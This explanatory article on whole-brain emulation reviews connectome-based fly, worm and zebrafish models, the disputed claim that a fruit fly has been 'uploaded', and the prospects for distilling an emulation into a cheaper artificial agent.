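The cost given for a human emulation looks low, even as an optimistic estimate. By Schons's own extrapolation, a first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, more than the estimate for the entire emulation. The emulation estimate therefore makes sense only if microscopes and storage become much cheaper. If nobody can record a whole mouse brain before late this century, a mouse emulation in the 2030s is possible only if researchers can infer most of the neurons' behaviour from their structure.

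In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute gave the same estimate of three to eight years for fruit fly and zebrafish emulations, and said that a human one was probably a few decades away. It described this as a question of when, not if. The article is about the 2025 report and quotes Schons and Anton Arkhipov, an Allen Institute scientist who co-wrote the report, so it isn't an independent opinion.

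AI could bring these dates forward, and it has already transformed proofreading, the largest expense in the 2023 estimate for a mouse. Schons doubts it will speed up everything else as much. Chemicals take time to soak into tissue, animals take time to grow, and microscopes have limited scanning speeds. More money and people might help with some of this, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

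Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, because no single brain will provide enough. The first human emulation would then be species-generic, and the estimates don't include the further step of copying a particular person.

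## What can simulated fly, worm and fish brains do today?

The most complete brain models so far are of fruit flies. A model built almost entirely from a fly's wiring can predict which neurons make the fly extend its proboscis (feeding tube) or clean its antennae. It doesn't simulate learning, hunger or a body. Several projects have since connected fly or worm wiring to simulated bodies and video games. These simulations look far more lifelike, but it is often hard to tell how much the wiring contributes to their behavior.

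### From a wiring map to a running model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the connectome of an adult fly's brain into a model of 127,400 spiking neurons. They did it as follows:

1. They made every neuron an identical leaky integrate-and-fire unit, which rests at -52 millivolts and spikes at -45.
2. They used software predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. Neurons that mainly release GABA or glutamate inhibit, and all others excite.
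3. They set the strength of each connection in proportion to its number of synapses.
4. They made chosen sensory neurons fire at a chosen average rate and recorded which other neurons responded.

If neuron $j$ makes $n_{ji}$ synapses onto neuron $i$, the strength of the connection is

$w_{ji} = \pm\, n_{ji} \times 0.275 \text{ mV}$

with a minus sign if $j$ is inhibitory. The 0.275 is the only number they adjusted. They chose it so that a strong sugar signal would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. Under the model's equations, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Weaker connections matter only when several spikes arrive close together.

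Many of this model's predictions held, even though nobody trained it on behaviour or brain recordings. It correctly predicted that all ten cell types already linked to feeding would respond to sugar, and that eight of them could trigger MN9. It identified only three of the five cell types that experiments had found necessary for feeding.

The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibits feeding, although researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to mild salt. When Shiu and colleagues used light to activate the neurons in real flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar. They still extended it towards strong sugar, as the model had predicted.

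Given the sensory inputs and the outputs of a known grooming circuit, the model identified the circuit's main neurons. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to one neuron in this circuit, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate that neuron strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The synapse counts alone would not have revealed so large a difference.

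Overall, 91 per cent of 164 testable predictions matched experiments. This figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because 106 of the predictions came from a screen in which most cell types had no effect. The model was right about 101 of those 106, or 95 per cent, but always answering "no effect" would have scored 87 per cent. A better sign of its accuracy is that ten of the 11 cell types it predicted would trigger the proboscis did so. Outside the screen, 84 per cent of its predictions were correct.

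The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, so inhibiting them before then has no effect. This probably explains why the model missed Phantom, a cell type that seems to trigger feeding by switching off another inhibitory neuron. It also missed Usnea, a cell type that apparently depends on neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

To check that the wiring mattered, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random. Sugar then activated MN9 in only one of 100 simulations, whereas it did so in every simulation with the real wiring. But they had chosen the value of 0.275 to suit the real wiring, so it would have been fairer to readjust it for each shuffled brain.

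### Training the missing parameters

Assuming that all neurons are identical is crude. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) kept the wiring fixed and used deep learning to find some of the properties that a connectome doesn't show. Their model covers the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

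The connectome determined which neurons connect and by how many synapses, and other data determined whether each connection excites or inhibits. That left 734 unknown numbers: a resting voltage and a response speed for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types. The researchers fitted these numbers, along with a small decoder, by training the network to estimate motion in video clips. The decoder received neural activity from only one moment at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself.

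The training used no brain recordings, so Lappalainen and colleagues could test the model against recordings from 26 earlier studies. They trained 50 versions and looked mainly at the ten that did the task best. Together, these ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to light getting brighter or darker. They also correctly predicted which cells are the fly's well-known motion detectors, T4 and T5, and how these cells work.

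Accurate predictions required both the real wiring and training on the task. With the real wiring and random values for the 734 numbers, the model still predicted preferences for light and dark but did poorly on the direction of motion. It predicted neural activity poorly when it was trained with only a rough map of which cell types connect.

Even together, they didn't determine how every cell would respond. One type of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. Some of the 50 versions got this right, some made it prefer downward motion, and others gave it no preference. The average task errors of the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so task performance barely distinguished the right mechanism from its opposite. One recording from that cell type would have ruled out the wrong groups.

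The approach may work best where connections are sparse. In a test with artificial networks that read handwritten digits, Lappalainen and colleagues treated one network as the brain and trained another with the same connections to imitate its function. When 10 per cent of possible connections existed, the activity of matching neurons had a typical correlation of 0.85. At 80 per cent, the correlation fell to 0.38, because the second network had many more ways to do the task.

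More recent work has used connectome models to look for new circuits. John's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* (June 2026) described a model that identified ten types of neuron likely to help coordinate antennal grooming.

### Adding a body

Unlike those two models, BAAIWorm acts on a simulated world that responds. Zhao and colleagues described it in *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2024). It includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each divided into several compartments, and a soft body with 96 muscles. The researchers adjusted the connections until the neurons' activity rose and fell together much as it does in recordings. The simulated worm zigzags towards food, like a real one.

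BAAIWorm models each neuron in more detail than the fly models do, but it covers less than half of the worm's tiny nervous system and only one main behaviour. Its mapping from motor neurons to muscles is also fitted rather than reconstructed from the worm's own connections.

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up whose head of engineering is Philip Shiu, released a video of the simulated fly in a virtual body, walking towards food, stopping to groom off dust, and eating. Its chief executive then announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly (Andregg, 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*). Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account.

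Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the Shiu model, the model calculates the brain's response, and a few of its output neurons steer the body. The brain's wiring accounts for only part of the resulting behavior.

| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| How signals spread from taste and touch neurons to output neurons | The connectome, through the Shiu model |
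| How strongly sugar or dust activates sensory neurons | Values chosen by hand |
| How much an output neuron changes speed or turning | Values chosen by hand |
| How the legs move in walking | Existing controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Activity in the visual system | The Lappalainen model, with little effect on behaviour |

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* put this brain at over 125,000 neurons, but Eon's technical account gives about 140,000. The difference may come from the version of the map. Shiu and colleagues used an earlier release, while the complete FlyWire connectome has 139,255 neurons, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique of Eon's claim.

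By that count, the 2024 model has about 91 per cent of the brain's neurons. It passes the 90 per cent threshold in the full-length State of Brain Emulation report but not the later threshold of 95 per cent. Even with more neurons, Eon's fly wouldn't be a minimal emulation, because the definition also requires different types of cell, and the model's neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons.

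Andregg also credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". This appears to be the figure for the 164 predictions of the earlier model, most of which concern whether stimulating or silencing certain neurons affects the proboscis. It doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. (The launch announcement, as Human Progress reposted it, gave 95 per cent, which matches the result of the screen alone.)

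The sharpest criticism in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* is that a short script could have replaced the brain model. A script telling the body to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward would produce much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with its own walking routine can hide a brain model's mistakes by turning a badly timed signal into a normal step. The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, wants developers to compare a model's internal activity with a real fly's, including when the fly isn't doing a task.

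Eon acknowledges most of the technical limits. It calls the visual activity "decorative" and says that its fly doesn't prove that structure alone can produce the full range of a fly's behaviour. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and might be better described as a digital twin or an embodied model (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). That is a fair description of a useful piece of engineering, unlike "uploaded".

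### A larger map and a fly that plays Doom

One problem for Eon was that its connectome covered only the brain. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, roughly the equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into leg movements. On 3 September 2026, Google Research and the Janelia research campus published a map of about 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Modellers can now follow signals from the senses through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles, although the map doesn't include the muscles.

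Within days, programmers had connected it to video games. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) describes Alex Wormuth's version, which plays Doom. Each frame stimulates sensory neurons, and the program converts the resulting activity into key presses. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a learning signal. It wasn't yet clear whether the model would learn to survive. In Jessica Paquette's version of Super Mario 64, Mario repeatedly flew into a wall. She said that she made it "just for fun" and that AI wrote all the code.

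In another demonstration, a simulated fly played Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music. Its creator acknowledged that it was overtrained on one song, couldn't play others, and made little use of what was on the screen. Mineault (2026) concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find didn't show a complete loop from sensation to movement.

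### How training can make the connectome irrelevant

Mineault's main objection is to projects that train a very flexible policy on top of the connectome or adjust the system by passing gradients back through it. Suppose the model's activity $h_t$ and the agent's action $a_t$ follow

$h_{t+1} = \sigma(W h_t + U x_t), \quad a_t = D_\phi(h_t)$

where $x_t$ is the game image, $U$ feeds it to the sensory neurons, $W$ is the wiring, $\sigma$ is a simple response curve, and $D_\phi$ is a trained network that chooses the action. If $h_t$ still contains the information needed to play, a flexible $D_\phi$ can learn to extract it. But many random choices of $W$ would preserve that information too. Engineers already exploit this in reservoir computing, where they leave a random network fixed and train only what reads its activity.

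If training also changes $W$, the connection strengths no longer come from the fly, and the connectome is only an unusual starting point for an ordinary network. If training changes only $U$, it can find artificial inputs that make the neurons produce whatever activity the game requires. In either case, good play shows that the training worked without showing that the fly's wiring helped.

*The digital sphinx* (2026), from Bing Wen Brunton's group, made the point with a deliberately absurd model. The group connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train a separate network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs.

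This doesn't directly refute Eon's model. The Transmitter reported that Eon had used reinforcement learning to join the parts together, but Eon says that the links between brain and body were chosen by hand and that only the body's controllers were trained. The simple script is therefore a better comparison for Eon's fly, and the sphinx is a better comparison for the games.

The sphinx experiment also lacked an obvious control, a random network in place of the worm's. Brunton and colleagues argued that one would have worked just as well, but they hadn't tried it, and their reviewers asked them to. One reviewer pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so their wiring may be good at producing the rhythm that walking needs. It might be much harder to get a worm's brain to find food by sight.

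Lappalainen and colleagues also passed gradients through a connectome, but Mineault's objection applies much less to their work. They trained only 734 parameters inside the network and judged it by whether individual neurons behaved like real ones. A flexible decoder can't make the neurons match a fly's, even if it produces the right movement from them.

### Rewired networks

Researchers could settle whether the wiring matters by replacing it with rewired or random wiring of the same size, then training and tuning every version equally. A good rewired network keeps each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. A computer can make one by repeatedly picking two connections, say from A to B and from C to D, and swapping their targets so that A connects to D and C to B. If the real connectome still does better, its advantage must come from something more specific than how many connections each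 neuron has.

Two groups have tried this on flies, with opposite results. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu et al., 2026) used the fly's wiring as the layout of a network that controls a simulated fly. The network first imitated an ordinary artificial controller, then improved by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained alternative networks the same way and measured how far the fly's body strayed from the correct angle.

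| Controller | Error when walking straight at 2 cm/s | Error in the sharpest turns at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Real fly wiring | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Rewired, same inputs and outputs per neuron | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Random, same total number of connections | 12.1° | 125.4° |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8° | 13.9° |

This is the best evidence so far that a connectome can help an artificial agent. One weakness is that all connections in the rewired and random networks had equal strength, while those in the real network had strengths based on synapse counts. But Jin and colleagues report that the real wiring also did better without the strengths based on synapse counts.

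It is less clear that the network works like a fly's brain. Each "neuron" holds 32 numbers instead of a voltage and has its own trainable properties. Jin and colleagues also treated glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory, so about a quarter of the neurons have opposite effects in the two models. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory, their model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding. The useful part of the wiring may therefore be a broad feature, such as short routes from the senses to the motor neurons. A stricter control would preserve those routes by shuffling connections only within each pair of brain regions.

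Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, ran the test on the Lappalainen model and found no advantage for the real wiring when the networks started training afresh. The average error was 0.516 for the real wiring and 0.517 for five rewired networks. The real wiring had seemed much better in an earlier comparison, with an error of 0.514 after five training steps against 0.698 for a random network, but both networks had started from parameters already trained on the real wiring.

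Dhiman's result is a good warning about unfair starting points but weak evidence that wiring doesn't matter. The networks trained for only five or ten steps, and neither seems to have learned the task. They had to report a direction as two coordinates, and if the error is an average over both, as is usual, always answering zero would give an error of 0.5. The rewiring was also light, with 250,000 swaps among each network's 1.5 million connections. A swap changes two connections, so at least two-thirds of the real wiring remained.

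Nor does a tie in learning speed contradict Lappalainen and colleagues, who found that detailed wiring helped to predict the activity of real neurons.

### Forecasting a fish's brain

To test whether a model behaves like a real brain, researchers need recordings to compare it with, ideally from the whole brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) provides such recordings for a larval zebrafish. It covers 71,721 neurons, recorded for about two hours while the fish, with its head held still, responded to nine kinds of visual scene. In one, stripes drifted beneath the fish, the fish moved its tail as if swimming against a current, and the computer changed the stripes' speed in response.

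A model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and has to predict the next half-minute for every neuron. The recording has one image every 0.914 seconds, so this means 32 predictions per neuron. The score at each step is the average size of the errors:

$\text{MAE}_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lvert \hat A_{h,n} - A_{h,n} \rvert$

where $\hat A_{h,n}$ is the predicted activity of neuron $n$ at step $h$, $A_{h,n}$ is the recorded activity, and $N$ is the number of neurons. The benchmark averages this over many starting points. Models train on 70 per cent of the recording from eight of the scenes, and never see the ninth until the final test.

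Lueckmann and colleagues found that several models generally predicted activity better than simple guesses, such as each neuron's recent average. The best model was a network with 18 million parameters that worked directly on the three-dimensional video instead of on a separate activity trace for each neuron. The models that used traces seemed to gain little from information about other neurons. This is odd, since neurons in a brain affect each other, and it suggests that the models could still improve a lot.

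These forecasters aren't emulations, because they learn patterns in the activity without representing synapses. Calcium signals change slowly enough that recent activity alone predicts the next few seconds fairly well. All the data come from one fish, so a good score doesn't show that a model would work on another.

The same fish may eventually allow a much better test of how much knowing a brain's wiring helps predict its activity. After the recording, the researchers imaged the fish's brain with an electron microscope, and specialists are now correcting the resulting wiring map. Once they finish, modellers could give one forecasting model the fish's real connections and another a rewired version, and see which predicts the recorded activity better.

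## Could a brain emulation be used to train a cheaper artificial agent?

A brain emulation could probably be used to train a cheaper artificial agent, at least for behaviour that lasts seconds or minutes, but nobody has a mammal emulation to try it with. A working emulation would be a much better teacher than a living brain, because researchers could read and change everything in it. Running a human emulation for a year might cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the aim of distilling it would be to produce a network that does the same useful work for far less.

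Researchers have already distilled a detailed model of one neuron. They have also used artificial networks as stand-ins for brains and found that a student that matches its teacher's activity often doesn't work in the same way.

### What an emulation could provide

A brain recording captures a moment that will never recur exactly, but with an emulation, researchers could save the brain's complete state just before a decision and run it from there as often as they liked. If the emulation includes random noise like a real brain's, 1,000 runs of an emulated person driving towards a junction might produce 550 right turns and 450 runs in which the person goes straight on. Researchers could then train the student on these estimated probabilities, which make distillation efficient and are accurate to within about three percentage points.

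Researchers could also choose the emulation's inputs. If two candidate students drive the same way on ordinary roads but differently on flooded ones, researchers could put the emulation on a flooded road and see which student matches it. They could also intervene in the emulation, for example by silencing a group of neurons for half a second to find out what those neurons contribute.

An emulation would also suit DAgger, which needs an expert to label the situations a learner gets into. However, the emulation's choices depend partly on its memories and expectations, so it has to reach the learner's situation in a sensible state of mind. One option is to feed it everything the learner sees while the learner controls the body. But a brain expects its own commands to move its body, and here the body would move without them. It may be better to let the emulation control the body most of the time,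 give the learner control for a few seconds, and then see how the emulation recovers.

The largest gain from training an agent on an emulation's internal activity, rather than only its actions, is the amount of information. Zheng and Meister estimated that a person's behaviour conveys about 10 bits a second. A single neuron that spikes about once a second, with each spike timed to the millisecond, could convey up to 11. Much of that would be noise, and neurons share a lot of their information, so 86 billion of them wouldn't provide 86 billion times as much, but they would still provide far more than behaviour does.

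A human brain emulation would produce too much data to store. If the average neuron spikes once a second and each spike takes five bytes to record, the emulation would produce 430 gigabytes of data every second, or about nine exabytes in a year of 16-hour waking days. The artificial agent would have to train while the emulation ran, or on a small selection of the data.

### Copying a brain one region at a time

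An engineer could train one large student on all of this at once, but it would probably be easier to divide the brain into regions. Let $u_r(t)$ be the signals that enter region $r$ at time $t$, and $y_r(t)$ the signals that leave it. A small network $M_r$ learns to produce the second from the first by minimising

$L_r = \sum_t D\big(y_r(t),\ M_r(u_r(1),\dots,u_r(t))\big)$

where $D$ measures the difference between the region's real output and the network's. Training could then go as follows:

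1. Run the emulation through a wide range of tasks and log the signals that cross each region's borders.
2. Train a network for each region on its log.
3. Replace one region of the emulation with its network and keep the rest running.
4. Run the original region alongside, give it the same inputs as the network, and use its outputs to correct the network.
5. Replace the other regions in the same way, then train all the networks together to match the emulation's behaviour.

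The fourth step is needed because regions send signals to each other in loops. A network's mistakes change what other regions send back, so it soon receives inputs that were not in its log. A cloned driver drifts in the same way, and the remedy is the same, with the original region serving as the expert.

The third step is also a good test. If the rest of the brain carries on normally with the replacement in place, the network has captured what the other regions need from the original, which a high score on the log wouldn't show.

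Most of the savings would have to come after networks have replaced all the original regions. Until then, the networks exchange the individual spikes of millions of neurons, and producing those spikes takes a lot of computation. Afterward, the engineer can replace the spikes with much shorter lists of numbers and let the networks learn what to put in them.

Gwern's *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* (2023) proposed a similar structure, but for building the emulation itself from incomplete data. An AUNN, a type of network Gwern had suggested earlier, takes a position in a dataset as input and predicts the data at that position. The proposal adds two inputs, the brain region and the individual, so that a single network can model every region of many brains.

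Gwern proposed a way to train on brain data that don't fit together. The recording of single neurons comes from one mouse, the EEG from a second and the wiring map from a third, and some regions have hardly any data from any animal. The proposal combines two kinds of training signal. Each module learns to predict whatever detailed data exist for its own brain region. The modules also pass each other short numerical summaries, called embeddings, and together they must reproduce measurements of the whole brain, such as EEG, fMRI or even an IQ score. A penalty on long-range connections keeps the modules from using more of them than they need.

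As scans improved, researchers could replace individual modules with more realistic simulations. Gwern also hoped that people's brains are similar enough that a model trained on many of them could learn to imitate a new person from scans of only the most distinctive regions.

Gwern admits to "furiously handwaving" over the whole-brain signals. Many of them don't let a computer calculate how each parameter should change, so training would need slower trial-and-error methods. A more basic weakness is that many different brains could produce the same EEG and IQ score. A complete emulation would remove most of these difficulties by providing detailed data on every region from the same brain at the same time. The modular design may therefore be more practical for compressing an emulation than for creating one.

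### A network that copied one neuron

The closest real precedent is a much smaller experiment from 2021, in which Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained a deep network to reproduce a detailed computer model of one neuron from a rat's cortex. Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), describes the experiment.

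The teacher was a multi-compartment model of a large pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. It had synapses spread over all its branches and 12 kinds of ion channel. The researchers stimulated these synapses at random for more than 200 hours of simulated time. The student had to use only the incoming spikes to predict the cell's voltage and whether it would spike in each millisecond.

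They repeated the experiment with two simpler teachers: a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and the same pyramidal cell without NMDA receptors. These receptors respond more strongly when neighbouring synapses are also active, which lets a branch react to combinations of inputs.

| Teacher | Student | Input history the student used | Spike score | Voltage variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire neuron | One hidden unit | 80 milliseconds | 0.997 | 79.8% |
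| Cortical neuron without NMDA receptors | One layer of 128 units | 43 milliseconds | 0.991 | 95.0% |
| Complete cortical neuron | Seven layers of 128 units | 153 milliseconds | 0.991 | 94.6% |

The spike score is the chance that the student gives a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would score 0.5. The researchers trained 137 networks of different sizes and found that students of the complete neuron needed between five and eight layers to score at least 0.991.

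That score sounds better than it is because spikes are rare. The model neuron was silent for about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent, which the researchers used for the simplest neuron, a student would predict about two false spikes for every real one. Many of these would probably be only a few milliseconds early or late, since the predicted spikes clustered tightly around the real ones. Whether such small timing errors matter depends on how the next neuron responds to them.

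The student was trained only on random activity spread over the whole cell, but its predictions also stayed close to the teacher's when the researchers stimulated a few branches or made many synapses fire in waves. Deeper students were more accurate on these unfamiliar inputs, which is encouraging for distillation. The seven-layer student ran about 2,000 times faster than its teacher, although part of the gain came from running it on a graphics chip, and the researchers did not compare the two systematically.

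A speed-up of 2,000 times doesn't make a cheap brain, however. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, says that one cortical neuron took around 600 to 900 artificial ones to simulate. The connections between the student's seven layers alone require about 200,000 calculations for each millisecond, compared with 4 to 40 for a point neuron. With one such student for each of 86 billion neurons, a human brain would need at least 17,000 petaflops. That is more than the 10,000 petaflops or so that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for emulating a human brain with simpler neurons. (AI chips are unusually fast at the kind of arithmetic the students use, so the difference in cost would be smaller.)

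Copying every neuron separately can therefore reduce the computing power needed to run a very detailed emulation. To need much less computing power than an ordinary emulation, a student has to summarise what large groups of neurons do together. The single-neuron result doesn't show how well that would work. A group may or may not be simpler to describe than its members, in the way that the pressure of a gas is simpler to describe than the movements of its molecules.

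The result may also overstate how well the method works, because the teacher was a rat neuron. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compared human and rat neurons from the same layers of the cortex. Networks with 128 units per layer predicted the human neurons less accurately than the rat neurons at every network depth tested. Human neurons have larger and more complex branches, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply.

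The number of students an engineer would have to train is less of a problem. Beniaguev writes that an animal's brain appears to have only several hundred types of neuron. If one student could stand in for every neuron of a type, with adjustments for where each neuron's synapses are, the experiment would need to be repeated only a few hundred times. Davison and Appukuttan (2022), in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, discuss work by Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan, who connected such students together in place of detailed neuron models to simulate larger circuits in the cortex.

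### What the teacher would cost

The main running cost of a human emulation is the hardware needed to hold it in memory. At the earlier estimate of 1 to 3 petabytes, it would fill about 12,500 to 37,500 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H100. If it used 20,000 chips rented at $2 an hour each, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour.

A year of 16-hour waking days has 5,840 hours, so the cost of a waking year at human speed is

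$5{,}840 \times \$40{,}000 \approx \$234 \text{ million}$

If the emulation ran five times as fast on the same chips, the cost would fall to about $47 million. These figures are rough. With half or twice as many chips, the cost at human speed would be $117 million or $467 million. The figures also assume that the emulation doesn't need sleep. If it needs sleep to store memories properly, a full year at human speed would cost about $350 million. None of this includes the cost of building the emulation, which might be tens of billions of dollars or more.

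Five times human speed is probably close to the limit for this design. A detailed model may have to update every neuron 10,000 times per second of brain time, and all the chips have to finish one update before any of them starts the next. At human speed, that leaves 100 microseconds for each update. Each chip would hold about 4.3 million neurons, and updating them might take 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, each update has to finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves nine for synapses and for messages between chips. At ten times, it has to finish in 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neurons alone.

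Existing simulations are far slower than this. The human-sized model by Lu and colleagues ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. At that speed, simulating a year's waking hours on 20,000 chips would take more than 40 years and cost $15 billion to $28 billion.

Even at the optimistic price, one hour of emulation would cost as much as 200 hours of demonstrations from a skilled person who charges $200 an hour. An engineer who wants only examples of behaviour would do better to hire people. The emulation is worth running for data that people can't provide, such as internal activity, repeated decisions from the same state and the effects of interventions.

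The cost is also easier to justify if the training happens only once. Any number of copies of the student could use the same training, and a student running on eight chips would cost $16 an hour at the same rent, 1/2,500 as much as its teacher. Nobody knows whether such a small student could do the job. Much of what a brain does, such as controlling breathing and digestion, would be useless to a software agent, so an engineer could leave some regions out.

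### Seconds and years

The same budget buys much more evidence about short stretches of behaviour than about long ones. A million two-second examples take 556 hours of emulated time and cost about $22 million. They can start from many different states and, with enough hardware, run in parallel. Synapses change little in two seconds, so the emulation's behaviour depends mainly on its starting state and on what it sees and hears. Training a student on these examples is close to ordinary distillation and would probably work well. An engineer could quickly check the result by testing the student on another few thousand clips.

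The same 556 hours would cover only five weeks of one continuous waking life. One example of how a person changes over a year costs $234 million at human speed, and a hundred examples would cost $23 billion. Adding hardware doesn't shorten each example, because later events in the year depend on earlier ones.

Errors also have much longer to grow. At one decision a second, a waking year contains 21 million decisions. A student that erred once in a million decisions would make about 21 mistakes, and an early one could alter what it learned for the rest of the year. DAgger could correct some of these, but only if the emulation ran alongside the student the whole time. Testing would also be slow and expensive, because a student might seem identical to the original for a month before its beliefs and habits began to diverge.

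Copying the brain's learning rules instead of the results of its learning wouldn't solve this problem. An emulation that can learn must contain such rules as explicit equations, although researchers have little good data from which to write them. But the rules apply to synapses, and a small network that stands in for a million neurons doesn't have those neurons' synapses. The engineer would have to teach the network how the whole region's responses change with experience, using examples of the region before and after many kinds of learning. That might be manageable for learning that takes minutes, such as getting used to a noise.

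Beniaguev, Segev and London suggest a way to avoid this difficulty. Only the first layer of their student corresponds to synapses, while the deeper layers describe how the cell combines its inputs. A circuit made of such students could learn by changing only the first layers. But this would again require the computation needed to model every neuron separately.

Long-term faithfulness matters most to someone who wants a copy of a particular person. An engineer who wants a capable agent could distil the emulation's current abilities and then continue with ordinary training. The agent would then learn in its own way and gradually depend less on the brain it came from.

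### Does matching activity copy the computation?

A student can reproduce a region's signals and still work differently inside. Researchers have studied this problem by using an artificial network as the teacher. They know exactly how the teacher works, so they can check what the student has learned.

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, built two teacher networks that both keep a running total of an input signal. In the first, called a line attractor, the neurons support each other's activity, so the total persists after the input stops. The second passes activity along a chain of patterns and holds the input only until the activity reaches the end of the chain. The researchers recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each teacher and trained a student on the recordings. For comparison,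 the largest recordings in mice cover about 1.4 per cent of the brain's neurons.

Both students matched the recorded activity extremely well, and both were line attractors, although the second teacher was not. The usual test for a line attractor compares how long a network's two most persistent patterns last. In both students, the most persistent pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. Some neuroscientists have treated a ratio of just two as a sign of a line attractor, and have used fitted models like these to argue that line attractors underlie behaviour such as aggression in mice.

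For simple networks, Qian and colleagues could calculate what goes wrong. Let $B$ be the teacher's matrix of connection strengths, $S$ a table of how its neurons' activities vary together, and $P$ a matrix that picks out the recorded neurons. After a very long recording, and leaving out a small term that keeps the calculation stable, the student's connections are

$\hat A = P B S P^\top \left(P S P^\top\right)^{-1}$

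If the researchers record every neuron, $P$ drops out, $S$ cancels, and $\hat A$ equals $B$, so the student recovers the teacher's connections exactly. If they record only some neurons, the influence of the unrecorded ones stays in $S$ and becomes part of the student's estimated connections between the recorded ones.

A partial recording can't make the teacher's memory look longer than it is if the two neurons in every pair affect each other equally, but connections in brains generally aren't so symmetrical. A shorter paper from the same group, *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs* (2024), showed that a student produced a repeating cycle of activity absent from its teacher.

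A wiring map helps a great deal. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) gave student networks the teacher network's connections but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how easily each becomes active. They then trained the students to match a few recorded neurons. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from a circuit that controls movement in larvae and the other from the system that tracks an adult fly's heading.

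The students predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance, but only when they were given the wiring. The number of recordings they needed depended on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, not on the network's size. If large brains also have fairly few such patterns, a modest number of recordings could be enough to predict much of their activity. Beiran explained at the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024) that wiring alone was often not enough to determine a network's activity, but that adding recordings from a small group of neurons could be. Similarly, in the fly vision model by Lappalainen and colleagues, wiring and task training together still left some cells' responses undetermined.

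A high similarity score may also depend as much on the choice of images as on the match between student and teacher. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced brain recordings with the activity of known artificial networks. They then tested whether the most common comparison methods, including regression from one system's activity to the other's, could identify which kind of network had produced the activity. Success varied a lot and depended heavily on which images they used.

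Accurate forecasts can mislead in the same way. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish as the teacher, with a known circuit from the eyes to the neurons that control swimming. A search guided by a language model found students that predicted new data of a familiar kind better than any previous model. These students failed on new kinds of stimuli because they had learned statistical shortcuts. Students that started with information about the circuit's structure recovered the mechanism.

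*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* found the same weakness in networks fitted to neural recordings. Standard networks poorly predicted what happened when researchers used light to switch neurons on or off. Adding some biological details, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved the predictions in both simulated data and recordings from mice.

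### What full access would solve

If the teacher were an emulation, engineers could record every neuron, which would remove one cause of the mistake that Qian and colleagues describe. Engineers could also use a much wider range of inputs than any animal experiment allows, which should catch many of the shortcuts that the simulated zebrafish revealed.

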